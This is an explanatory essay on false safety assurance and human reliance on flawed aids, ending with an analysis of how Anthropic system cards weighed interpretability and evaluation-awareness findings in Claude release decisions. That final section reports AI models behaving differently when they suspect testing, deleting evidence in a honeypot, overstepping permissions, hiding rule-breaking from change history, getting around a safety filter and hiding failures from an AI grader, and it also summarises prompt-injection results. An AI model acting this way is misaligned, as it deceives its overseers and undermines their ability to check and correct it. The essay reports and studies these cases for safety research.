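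The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) lists organisational barriers to communicating critical safety information among the causes of the accident. Rae and Alexander note that the Board also criticised NASA's frequent use of slides that oversimplified technical issues, and held that engineers should have given managers a quantified range of uncertainty. The slides' brevity was only part of the problem. Longer slides might not have changed the managers' minds, because they had said that the foam strike was not a safety issue before any analysis began, and the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

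Words can also lose their meaning as they move between departments. In 2009 the Australian government began paying for home insulation, and industry representatives told officials about deaths in New Zealand linked to foil insulation. Rae and Alexander found that summaries reduced such discussions to short items about training. Some people had used "fraud" to include incompetent and poor-quality installation, but the auditors ended up checking paperwork for financial fraud. Four young installers died within five months, two of them after using metal staples with foil insulation.

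### Tests that could not have raised an alarm

Communicating a test's results better would not help if the results contained no useful information. Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people more confidence than its findings about real problems justify. It differs from neglecting safety because the organisation does the work, often at great expense, and from ignoring a known danger because the people in charge sincerely believe the work has shown the system to be safe.

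Rae and Alexander identified cases by looking for activities that should have provided new information about safety but left the organisation's beliefs unchanged. A good test of a safe system will often leave beliefs unchanged too, so an organisation assessing its own tests needs to ask whether a bad result would have changed anyone's mind, because a test has no value for the decision if it wouldn't.

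Their clearest example of a test that could not find the problem comes from the Boeing 787. Two 787s had battery failures in January 2013. The battery manufacturer had scanned every battery for debris and wrinkles inside the cells and rejected fewer than one percent. Investigators later found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show these defects. The scan's sensitivity to them was therefore close to zero, so a battery that passed was about as likely to have one as a battery that had not been scanned.

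The manufacturer had also driven a nail into a battery cell to see whether a short circuit would spread, and concluded from this single documented test that it would not. A supplier used this conclusion in its risk analysis, Boeing used the supplier's analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's. Each review seemed to add confidence, although they all depended on the same assumption. The final analysis put the chance of a cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours, but both failures occurred within the first 52,000 hours.

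The space shuttle programme treated missing information as evidence that nothing had gone wrong. Before a flight in 2002, a report put the probability that foam would stay on the relevant part of the fuel tank at 99 percent. The calculation left out several known losses and counted flights with no record of the foam's condition as flights without foam loss. A review after the Columbia accident put the probability of foam loss at about 10 percent, ten times what the report had implied.

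People can also explain away a warning from a test. In 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico tested whether a cement barrier would hold back oil and gas. Pressure in the drill pipe kept rising, which should have counted as a failure. The crew attributed the rise to a supposed bladder effect and repeated the test on a smaller pipe. Pressure there stayed low, and they declared success even though pressure in the drill pipe remained high. The well blew out the same day, killing eleven people. An AI developer could make the same mistake by attributing every alarm to a faulty test environment and accepting the first clean run. Test environments are sometimes faulty, but the developer needs evidence of a fault before dismissing an alarm.

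Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that encourage probative blindness:

- People already believe strongly that the system is safe.
- Following the required procedure has replaced learning about safety as the aim.
- A test counts as a success when it finds nothing.
- Decision-makers want certainty and a final answer.
- The staff lack the right method, skills or information.
- The people doing the safety work are separated from those who design or operate the system.
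- It would be difficult or embarrassing to act on a bad result.

An evaluation in the week before an announced launch would easily meet the last condition, and probably the fourth.

A formal safety case can have the same weakness. Before one of Britain's Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan, its operators had commissioned a safety case for the type. According to the review of the crash, the people who produced it started from the belief that the aircraft was safe, so they put more effort into documenting that belief than into looking for dangers. The review proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases". Rae and Alexander think the new name would cause confusion, but they agree that the wording affects what people look for.

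Rae and Alexander present the seven conditions as hypotheses. They chose four disasters that already had detailed investigations, and mostly accepted the investigators' conclusions about causes. Knowing the outcome makes earlier warnings seem more obvious than they were. The study also doesn't compare the disasters with projects that ended well, many of which probably had strong beliefs, tight schedules and simplified slides too. The cases show that false assurance can happen in organisations with extensive safety procedures, but not how often it happens or which condition matters most. Rae and Alexander propose studying organisations that have had no accident, for instance by counting how often safety activities significantly change design or operations.

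### What is known about frontier-model auditors

The people in these studies were data scientists, law students, doctors, engineers and officials, and none of them was auditing a frontier model. Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with human teams, but their main result was whether the teams found the flaw, not whether they trusted their tools appropriately.

Closer evidence comes from AI systems that use these tools. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, the AI predictor tended to treat missing evidence as evidence of no effect, much as a person might take a clean chart as proof of safety. But an AI predictor may make this mistake for different reasons than a person would, so this result cannot replace a study of human auditors.

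Professional auditors might do better than the data scientists in the survey, since respondents who had more experience or read the tools' output accurately tended to be more cautious. But auditors might also find the newer tools harder to doubt. A natural-language autoencoder produces sentences, so there is no score axis to misunderstand, but a reader can read a story into a vague sentence at least as easily as into a chart. Executives who sign off on a release may never see the sentences.

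Researchers could test this by adapting Kaur and colleagues' scrambled charts. They could ask auditors to recommend release or refusal for a model with a known flaw. Some auditors would get a tool's real output, some would get output from an unrelated transcript, and some would get no tool. If unrelated output reassured auditors as much as real output did, the reassurance would not depend on the output's content. Comparison with the group without a tool would show whether having one made auditors' decisions better or worse, which the 2020 survey could not show.

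## Whether knowing a tool's flaws improves decisions

Telling people that a tool is often mistaken may reduce their over-trust, but it doesn't show them which results are wrong. They might check the doubtful results more carefully, or they might discount every result, including the correct ones.

The desired behaviour, which researchers call appropriate reliance, is to follow an aid when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Suppose an aid gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right about 80 of them. Three people might use it in the following ways.

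| User | Good advice followed (of 80) | Bad advice overridden (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all advice | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrides selectively | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Overrides a quarter of all advice at random | 60 | 5 | 65 |

The first two people are equally accurate, but only the second catches any of the aid's mistakes, which matters if a few mistakes are far more harmful than the rest. The third has become more suspicious of the aid but no better at telling its correct answers from its mistakes, and would do better to accept everything. Appropriate reliance also differs from reported trust, since people can say they trust an aid more without following it any more closely.

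### Showing people how the aid works

People might spot an aid's mistakes more easily if they could see how it reaches its answers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. In the first experiment, some of the 1,250 participants saw only the model's predictions, others also saw its formula, and a control group had no model. The simplest version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

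The formula overvalues extra bathrooms, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction, even though seeing the formula should have helped them notice the error. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much participants' answers varied), judging from the published test statistics. A repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

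People who saw the simplest version of the formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so misunderstanding the formula does not seem to have been the problem. In the first experiment, they also reported slightly more confidence in the model (0.25 points on a five-point scale) than people who saw only the predictions of a more complicated version, but they did not follow the model's predictions any more closely.

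The researchers suspected that all the figures on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself. In another experiment, with 800 participants, they showed some people a message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to consider it. The message moved people's estimates about a third of a standard deviation further from the model's inflated prices. Among people who saw the message, those with the formula no longer did significantly worse than those without it.

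This result is encouraging for warnings, but the message appeared for only two apartments, and the model was wrong about both. The experiment cannot show whether the same message would have led people to override a good prediction. Someone also had to know which cases were unusual, and a developer testing a new model may not know that.

Making people commit to an answer before seeing a model's advice may also help. In one experiment, 1,000 participants priced all twelve apartments before they learned they would get advice. Seeing the formula then did not make them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. But every participant estimated first, so the apparent benefit comes from a comparison with earlier experiments, which also differed in other ways.

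Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, set a task closer to a release decision. They showed 796 people explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, and asked which model would be more accurate in the real world. The Los Angeles model had scored better in its developers' checks on Los Angeles listings but did worse on the New York listings used to judge real-world accuracy.

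Participants chose correctly 61.6 percent of the time with SHAP charts and 54.8 percent with "placebo" charts of random numbers. The advantage of SHAP charts was about 9 points on one version of the data and 3 on the other. Participants who saw charts of the weights in a simple regression model did worse than the placebo group overall, at 50.9 percent. The researchers suspect that people with uninformative charts chose the model with the smaller error on the example shown, which would explain why the placebo group did better than chance. A genuine explanation can therefore lead to worse choices than a meaningless one, perhaps by distracting people from a simpler clue.

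### Explanations and wrong advice

In many experiments the aid is much more accurate than the people using it, so anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their scores. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by using tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. The 1,626 online participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. Participants with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that had most influenced the AI.

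On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Adding an explanation gave 88 percent, which is not a significant difference. On both the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

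On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got these reviews right, so the AI's mistakes may have been easy to recognise. Participants also learned after each answer whether they were correct, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such clear mistakes taught them to rely on the AI less.

Better explanations did not raise accuracy significantly either. On the beer reviews, however, 70 percent of participants who saw hand-picked explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. A developer who chose between tools by asking staff which they found useful could easily pick one that does not improve their decisions.

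### Stating how often the aid is wrong

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports that a model's stated accuracy significantly affected how often people switched to its predictions. In the experiment, 1,994 participants predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, saw the model's prediction, and could then change their own. Everyone saw the same model predictions, but the researchers gave the model's accuracy as 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent, or gave no figure.

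Halfway through, participants learned that the model had been right on 80 percent of the cases so far, and its stated accuracy mattered less after that. In a second experiment, some participants learned that it had been right on only 55 percent, and the stated accuracy then had at most a very small effect. People evidently take a model's track record into account when they see it.

Knowing a tool's overall accuracy changes how much people rely on it, but doesn't help them tell which of its answers are wrong. This is a serious limitation for someone sorting through forty predictions. It matters less to a sign-off panel weighing a single clean result, because the panel can use overall error rates in Bayes' rule. But the panel needs the sensitivity and the false positive rate separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide a tool's failures. If 5 percent of models are dangerous, a tool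 that never raises an alarm is 95 percent accurate even though it misses every dangerous model.

Helping people understand a tool's stated accuracy may not be enough to make them rely on it appropriately. In a study by He and Buijsman, people doing loan prediction tasks used a system too little even when analogies explained its stated accuracy, possibly because they overestimated their own ability.

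The AI's confidence in each answer is more informative in principle. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, seven of the AI's eight mistakes fell in the half of the reviews where it was less confident, so a careful person knew roughly where to look. They tried to direct attention there by showing the case for the alternative answer only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but doubting a recommendation helps only if the person can then work out the right answer, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

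It is also unclear how much the confidence display contributed to the rise from 82 to 89 percent, because no group saw the AI's recommendation without it. People may not give such displays much weight. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow it more than its confidence did. Confidence scores also have to be well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the AI is correct. Bansal and colleagues' AI initially produced poorly calibrated scores, which they fixed using examples with known answers. A developer who wants to know why a frontier model behaved oddly usually has no such examples.

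### When people see the aid fail

Watching an aid make mistakes can lead people to abandon it even when it is better than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five studies with 2,367 participants in total. Participants forecast how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Many first saw 10 or 15 forecasts by a statistical model, a person, or both, along with the true outcomes. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's later forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

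People's average errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in forecasts about the students and 90 to 97 percent larger in the airline rankings. Yet in all four studies that varied whether people saw the model perform, those who had seen it chose it less often. Of the people who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones, 83 percent saw the model do better. Even those 83 percent chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform, and the difference was significant in three of the four studies.

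The size of the effect varied, with the published test statistics corresponding to correlations from 0.12 to 0.38 between having watched both forecasters and rejecting the model. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had watched the model. Confidence in human forecasts fell significantly in only one of the four studies after people saw them, although the humans made larger errors than the model.

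This is under-use. Participants had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none, so they could not have been rejecting only the bad ones. If a few false alarms led the developer in the invented example to ignore her tool in the same way, her expected loss at the 2 percent prior would nearly double, from 10.9 to 20.

In the speed-dating experiments, by contrast, an exploratory analysis by Yin and colleagues found that people tended to rely more on the model after learning that it had been more accurate than they had, except when it fell well short of its stated accuracy. Their participants saw two overall scores, while Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw individual errors one after another. This may explain why the results differed, though the experiments weren't designed to test it. If it does, a developer who wants staff to know about a tool's failures should also show them how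 the tool compares with whatever they would use instead.

Another remedy for under-use is to give people some control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. But their changes may make the forecasts less accurate. When participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments adjusted the model's price estimates for ordinary apartments, their errors were larger on average than if they had left the estimates alone. In a release decision, freedom to adjust a risk estimate might keep sceptics using the tool, but it would also let someone who wants to launch lower the estimate.

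### Comparing the remedies

These effects come from different tasks and measures, so it isn't possible to rank the remedies precisely.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about a particular case (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Estimates moved a third of a standard deviation away from a wrong prediction | Not tried on correct predictions |
| Own estimate first (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Seeing the formula no longer made errors harder to correct | No direct comparison group |
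| Stated accuracy (Yin and colleagues) | Changed how often people followed the model | Does not identify the wrong answers |
| Recommendation with confidence (Bansal and colleagues) | Accuracy rose from 82 to 89 percent on beer reviews | Effect of confidence alone unknown |
| Explanation added to confidence (Bansal and colleagues) | 88 percent instead of 89, not significant | More acceptance of wrong advice on two of three tasks |
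| Examples of past forecasts, including errors (Dietvorst and colleagues) | Fewer people chose the better forecaster | Under-use |

The evidence that warnings help people correct actual mistakes is strongest for case-specific warnings and much weaker for general ones. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study, most of the students who saw a misleading explanation accepted the model despite a disclaimer. Every group saw the disclaimer, though, so it may have had some effect.

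Training with feedback is also hard to assess. Bansal and colleagues gave everyone feedback, so they had no untrained group for comparison. Their results on book reviews suggest that training works best when people can learn to recognise the aid's mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest that when people can't, showing them more failures may mostly teach them to avoid the aid.

### What the combined evidence adds

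The result of a single experiment may depend on its particular task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which involved decisions where a human made the final choice. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone, person or AI (g = −0.23). Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to either comparison.

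The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). One experiment described in the analysis used the same design for three tasks, and the results for two of them fit this pattern. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to override the AI. If they are right, appropriate reliance depends more on knowing the subject than on how a tool presents its results.

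A newer analysis by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), covers generative AI, which includes language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, they combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which appeared in the earlier analysis, and found the same overall pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). AI agents did nearly all of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors.

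This time, experiments with explanations showed larger improvements over people alone than experiments without them. That seems to contradict the 2024 analysis but is compatible with Bansal and colleagues' results. An explanation that makes people accept more advice will raise their scores if most of the advice is good, even if it makes them worse at noticing bad advice. The researchers call this comparison exploratory because experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in several other ways.

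### From laboratory tasks to release decisions

People making release decisions may use flawed tools better than the participants in these experiments did. Most participants were members of the public working quickly for small payments. People signing off on a release usually know the subject and have days or weeks to investigate. They can also ask for another test, while a participant pricing apartments could only accept or adjust a number. In the 2026 analysis, online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so professionals may do somewhat better than the laboratory results suggest. However, the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant.

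Expertise will probably help more with some tools than others. A safety researcher can read a transcript from a behavioural evaluation and disagree with the AI judge that scored it. But if an activation oracle reports that a model is hiding something, she cannot check this by reading the activations herself, so she has to rely on other evidence about the model.

Developers' lack of feedback is a more serious difference. Bansal and colleagues' participants judged 50 reviews in about 13 minutes and found out after each one whether they were right. Suppose a developer considers ten models a year, 5 percent are dangerous, and her tool misses 40 percent of the dangerous ones. The tool would clear a dangerous model about once every five years (10 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.2 a year), and even then the harm might go unnoticed. If she withholds a model after an alarm, she never finds out whether the alarm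 was correct. She wouldn't see the string of errors that put off Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, but she would also get almost no feedback to learn from.

Without feedback on an aid's accuracy, people judge it partly by whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked people to make 20 speed-dating predictions on which most people were confident, though not always right. Different participants saw models that agreed with the majority's answer on 40, 70 or 100 percent of these cases. In the next ten cases, people relied more on a model that had agreed with them more. When the researchers told participants how accurate the model had been overall, agreement mostly stopped affecting their reliance on it. People may therefore over-rely on an aid that shares their biases and neglect one that could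 correct them. A panel that already believes its model is safe may likewise regard a tool as reliable because it finds no problems. Testing the tool on models with known flaws would give the panel other evidence of its reliability, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

These experiments also studied people deciding alone, so whether warnings work in a group is still largely guesswork. A group might do better because one sceptical member could notice what the others have missed, or worse if junior members defer to a senior one or everyone has read the same summary.

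Finally, laboratory studies that paid bonuses rewarded participants for correct answers, whatever those answers were. In a release decision, one answer delays a product, and small laboratory payments provide little evidence about how people respond to that kind of pressure. Yin and colleagues found that a bonus of 10 cents per correct prediction had no significant effect, but they caution that much higher stakes might matter.

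Commercial pressure could also affect how people use what they know about a tool's flaws. Someone who wants to launch can cite the false positive rate to dismiss an alarm, but never mention the sensitivity when the result is clean. This would be a mistake with the invented release tool, because its alarms are stronger evidence than its clean results. A panel could make such selective doubt harder by recording, before the test, how much each possible result would change its estimate.

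## How developers used these tools in release decisions, 2025 to 2026

AI developers publish many of their test results but rarely explain how they weighed one result against another. Outsiders can look for visible effects of a finding, such as a delay, a restriction, extra training or a warning to users. A finding with no visible effect may still have influenced the people who approved the release. Three of Anthropic's system cards describe readings of a model's internals in enough detail to compare what the company found with what it then did.

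### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, often remarked during behavioural tests that someone might be testing it. In one conversation, a simulated user kept stating a strong political opinion and dropping it as soon as the model raised another view. The model replied that people don't change their minds this way and that the user was probably testing it. Refusals or remarks of this kind appeared in about 13 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits. Anthropic had to work out whether the model was behaving well only because it had noticed the tests.

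Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 describes a steering experiment on the model. Researchers first used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early snapshot of the model with the final one. On tests for misalignment, several of the features that had strengthened most during training concerned fake, fictional or machine-generated material. The researchers chose ten features on these themes and added four directions made from pairs of prompts. For one pair, they took the activations for a sentence describing the assistant as an AI undergoing testing and subtracted those for a sentence describing it as having a conversation with a user. They then suppressed these features and directions and recorded how the model behaved in scenarios where it could misbehave.

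| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, highest steered rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, which tempt the model to act in its own interest (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot, the model played an assistant that had passed a company's proprietary techniques to students. It learned that a compliance scan was coming and that deletions would go unlogged during a maintenance window before the scan. Without steering, the model refused to destroy the evidence, but it deleted the incriminating files when one of the testing-related directions was suppressed.

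Any strong enough disturbance might make a model misbehave, so the researchers repeated the honeypot test with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the others. None produced a misaligned action, which makes it fairly likely that the content of the suppressed directions mattered. The size of the effect is much less certain. Nine misaligned actions in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate between about 4 and 16 percent, and because this was the highest of many results, it is probably partly due to chance. The researchers had also adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest effects they could without making the model incoherent.

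Anthropic also cautions that the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning instead of removing its suspicion of a test, because the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should. It adds that the researchers' features only weakly predicted which of 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier snapshot contained misaligned actions. Suspicion of being tested seems to have been one influence on the model's behaviour, and probably not the main one. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, so its perfect unsteered score is weak evidence of how it would behave in unfamiliar situations.

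Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 under AI Safety Level 3, one of the tiers of protection in its safety framework. It had not established that the model needed that tier, but could not rule it out. In explaining this decision, Anthropic relied on automated capability tests and did not mention the steering experiment.

Anthropic also explains in the card why it did not think evaluation awareness undermined its view of the model as generally safe. The model had behaved similarly in tests and in early use, and many less obvious scenarios had not made it suspicious. Even with the strongest steering, it did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without any steering, when Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the honeypots and over 40 percent of the sabotage scenarios. This is a sensible argument for replacing the older model, but a weaker argument that the newer one is safe enough,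 particularly if customers will trust a more capable model with riskier work.

These tools visibly affected the tests but not the release. After early signs of evaluation awareness, Anthropic added a filter that rejected unrealistic messages from the auditor. The filter reduced evaluation awareness by about 25 percent and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5 percent. Anthropic also recommended that audits of a model's internals become standard in testing before release.

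### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says the main reason for the restriction was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model solved all 35 hacking challenges that Anthropic ran from a public benchmark, in every trial. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. Anthropic says its safety framework did not require the restriction.

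Behavioural tests therefore clearly changed this release. Their results were unusually persuasive because a model that has carried out an attack can evidently carry out similar ones, although the simulated networks lacked some of the defences of real networks. A finding of no misalignment is less persuasive because it has many more possible explanations.

A reassuring assessment of the same model proved misleading. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread use of a model inside the company. It called the review successful and made an early version available to staff on 24 February. Over the following weeks, staff observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful.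 In another, the model posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's intent.

Anthropic writes that it was not aware of the level of risk when it first deployed these versions internally. It had seen loosely similar behaviour while monitoring training, but it was unclear how this would carry over to real use. The incidents happened in long sessions on networked computers, which its automated audits covered poorly because they could not easily imitate such sessions.

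Interpretability was more useful for studying incidents after they happened. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. In one case, the model obtained the exact answer to an estimation problem by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its submitted answer shouldn't be too accurate. In another, it used a flaw to edit files it had no permission to change, and kept the edits out of the change history. Features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. Anthropic concluded that the model knew its actions were deceptive, even where its written reasoning left this unclear.

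Another episode suggests that such features can be active even when the model doesn't believe it is doing wrong. A safety filter had stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then left a place in the script where the user could add the permission later. Features for secrecy and evasion became active. But the activation verbalizer, the half of a natural-language autoencoder that writes the descriptions, indicated that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic interpreted the two readings together as evidence that the features tracked getting round a check, rather than a belief that doing so was wrong.

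The same explanation might apply to some of the cover-ups. The estimation problem case is stronger because the model wrote down its intention. Anthropic also warns that the verbalizer can invent details, and treats a concept as solidly supported only if the descriptions mention it consistently.

Anthropic also used these tools while the model was in training. It periodically sampled transcripts and flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception or reward hacking were unusually active. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. In one, the model emptied files because a bug had left it without a tool for deleting them. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active at the time, and Anthropic worried that rewarding this workaround could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

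The company sometimes fixed training problems it found through this monitoring, so interpretability had some practical effect. It never directly rewarded the model for keeping the features' activations low, which would have trained the model to pass the test.

One behavioural test addressed the worry that a model might misbehave too rarely for testers to notice. Researchers instructed Mythos Preview to take a harmless action in 1 percent of its responses and sampled 4,000 responses. It never took the action when it had no source of randomness or had to think of its own method. It took the action 18 times when they gave it a method for making random choices, and twice when they gave it only a random identifier. The model therefore seemed poor at deliberately misbehaving at a low rate, at least when it had to find its own method. The test can't rule out faults that are rare by accident.

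Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but probably also its greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs. Anthropic judged the overall risk from misaligned models to be very low but higher than before, and urged partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm.

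That warning is another visible effect, though staff had learned of the recklessness mainly by using the model. The internal signs of test awareness appeared in about 29 percent of transcripts but had no obvious effect on who received access.

### Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 to the general public in May 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of significant harm from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor on most measures of alignment, but it focused more on how its work would be graded.

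In roughly 0.1 percent of training episodes, the model's written reasoning speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task. Anthropic's monitoring also caught an example in ordinary internal use. An AI grader was reading the last part of each transcript and telling the model to keep working while its tests were failing. The model decided the grader was wrong, so it stopped writing the word "failed" and produced a large amount of successful output to push the earlier failures out of the part the grader could read.

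Researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes to look for similar thoughts that the model had not written down. They took activations from 50 random positions in each episode, translated them into prose with a natural-language autoencoder, and had another AI model judge whether the descriptions were about graders. About 5 percent of episodes contained awareness of graders although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In 0.5 percent, the awareness appeared exploitative. Anthropic says it does not trust the method to give precise rates. The 5 percent figure could be too low because the researchers read so few positions, and neither figure necessarily applies to the finished model.

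The researchers also ran the steering experiment on 200 audit scenarios, chosen partly because the model tended to mention tests in them. Suppressing any of three directions linked to testing or monitoring moderately increased misaligned behaviour, including deception and help with misuse. Self-preservation and power-seeking remained rare.

The controls were less reassuring than those for Sonnet 4.5. The researchers built them from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing these control directions also increased misaligned behaviour and reduced mentions of testing, though generally by less than suppressing the real ones. One control reduced mentions about as much as the real directions did. Steering also lowered the quality of the model's output. In the scenarios where misaligned behaviour increased most, the model often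 identified the problem in its reasoning and then ignored it in its answer. Steering may have caused these increases mainly by weakening the connection between the model's reasoning and its answer, rather than by changing whether it suspected a test.

Anthropic nevertheless thought it unlikely that evaluation awareness had significantly undermined its conclusions. It relied mostly on other evidence, such as the low rate of worrying behaviour in early internal use and audits that used real software projects. On probes for evaluation awareness, simulated audits based on real work sessions looked the most realistic. About 30 percent of them scored no higher than the median real session, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the probes could not distinguish the two.

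Anthropic released the model with no visible restrictions based on these internal findings. The findings did affect how openly the company described its doubts. It called the growing speculation about graders the most concerning trend in the model's training, and warned that monitoring models' written reasoning alone might not be enough to detect it.

### Whether the Opus 4.8 verdicts were too confident

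A critic argued in June 2026 that some verdicts in the Opus 4.8 card are more confident than its methods justify, because written reasoning can omit what matters, the model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, and the models judging it were closely related to it. Readers can check each reason fairly directly against Anthropic's own caveats.

The objection about written reasoning is largely right. Anthropic writes that the speculation about graders did not lead to more unwanted outward behaviour, but it had not tested specifically for "training-gaming" (behaving in order to score well in training), which would have best supported that conclusion. Mythos Preview pointed out this gap before publication, when Anthropic asked it to compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. It found the draft broadly accurate, and Anthropic agreed that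 better measurements would be desirable.

Anthropic's system card describes two possible explanations for the steering results on evaluation awareness. The steering may have worked as intended, in which case some of the model's honesty in tests depends on suspecting a test, or it may have merely disturbed the model, in which case the results can't show how the model would behave without that suspicion. Neither explanation supports much confidence in the audits, but the conclusion also rests on early internal use, which is evidence from real work. Anthropic notes that there was less of this use for Opus 4.8 than for Mythos Preview.

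Claude Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts for its successor's assessment. The two models could easily share blind spots, but this objection is weaker than it sounds. Replacing Opus 4.7 with another company's model might have helped little, given Hossain and colleagues' results on judges from different companies. Anthropic's staff also read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests.

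The clearest example of an overconfident verdict concerns prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic says in its summary that its safeguards close the gap between Opus 4.8 and the more robust Opus 4.7. Attackers had up to 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks in which the model operated a computer. When the models had safeguards and extended reasoning, attackers succeeded on 8 tasks against Opus 4.8 and 2 against Opus 4.7. Fourteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, and these results do not show that the gap had closed.

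In web browsing, with the same settings, attacks succeeded in 3.9 percent of scenarios for Opus 4.8 and 12.4 percent for Opus 4.7. This result fits the summary much better. But the attackers developed these attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused them on Opus 4.8, and Anthropic acknowledges that the attacks may have missed weaknesses particular to the newer model.

Anthropic also changed a threshold shortly before the assessment. Under the older version of its framework, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" people create weapons more destructive than a pandemic like COVID-19. Under the new version, the model must be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic calls this a clarification and says its earlier arguments that models fell below the old threshold would also work for the new one. But a model below the new threshold could still have met the old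 one, since a model can give significant help without replacing an expert.

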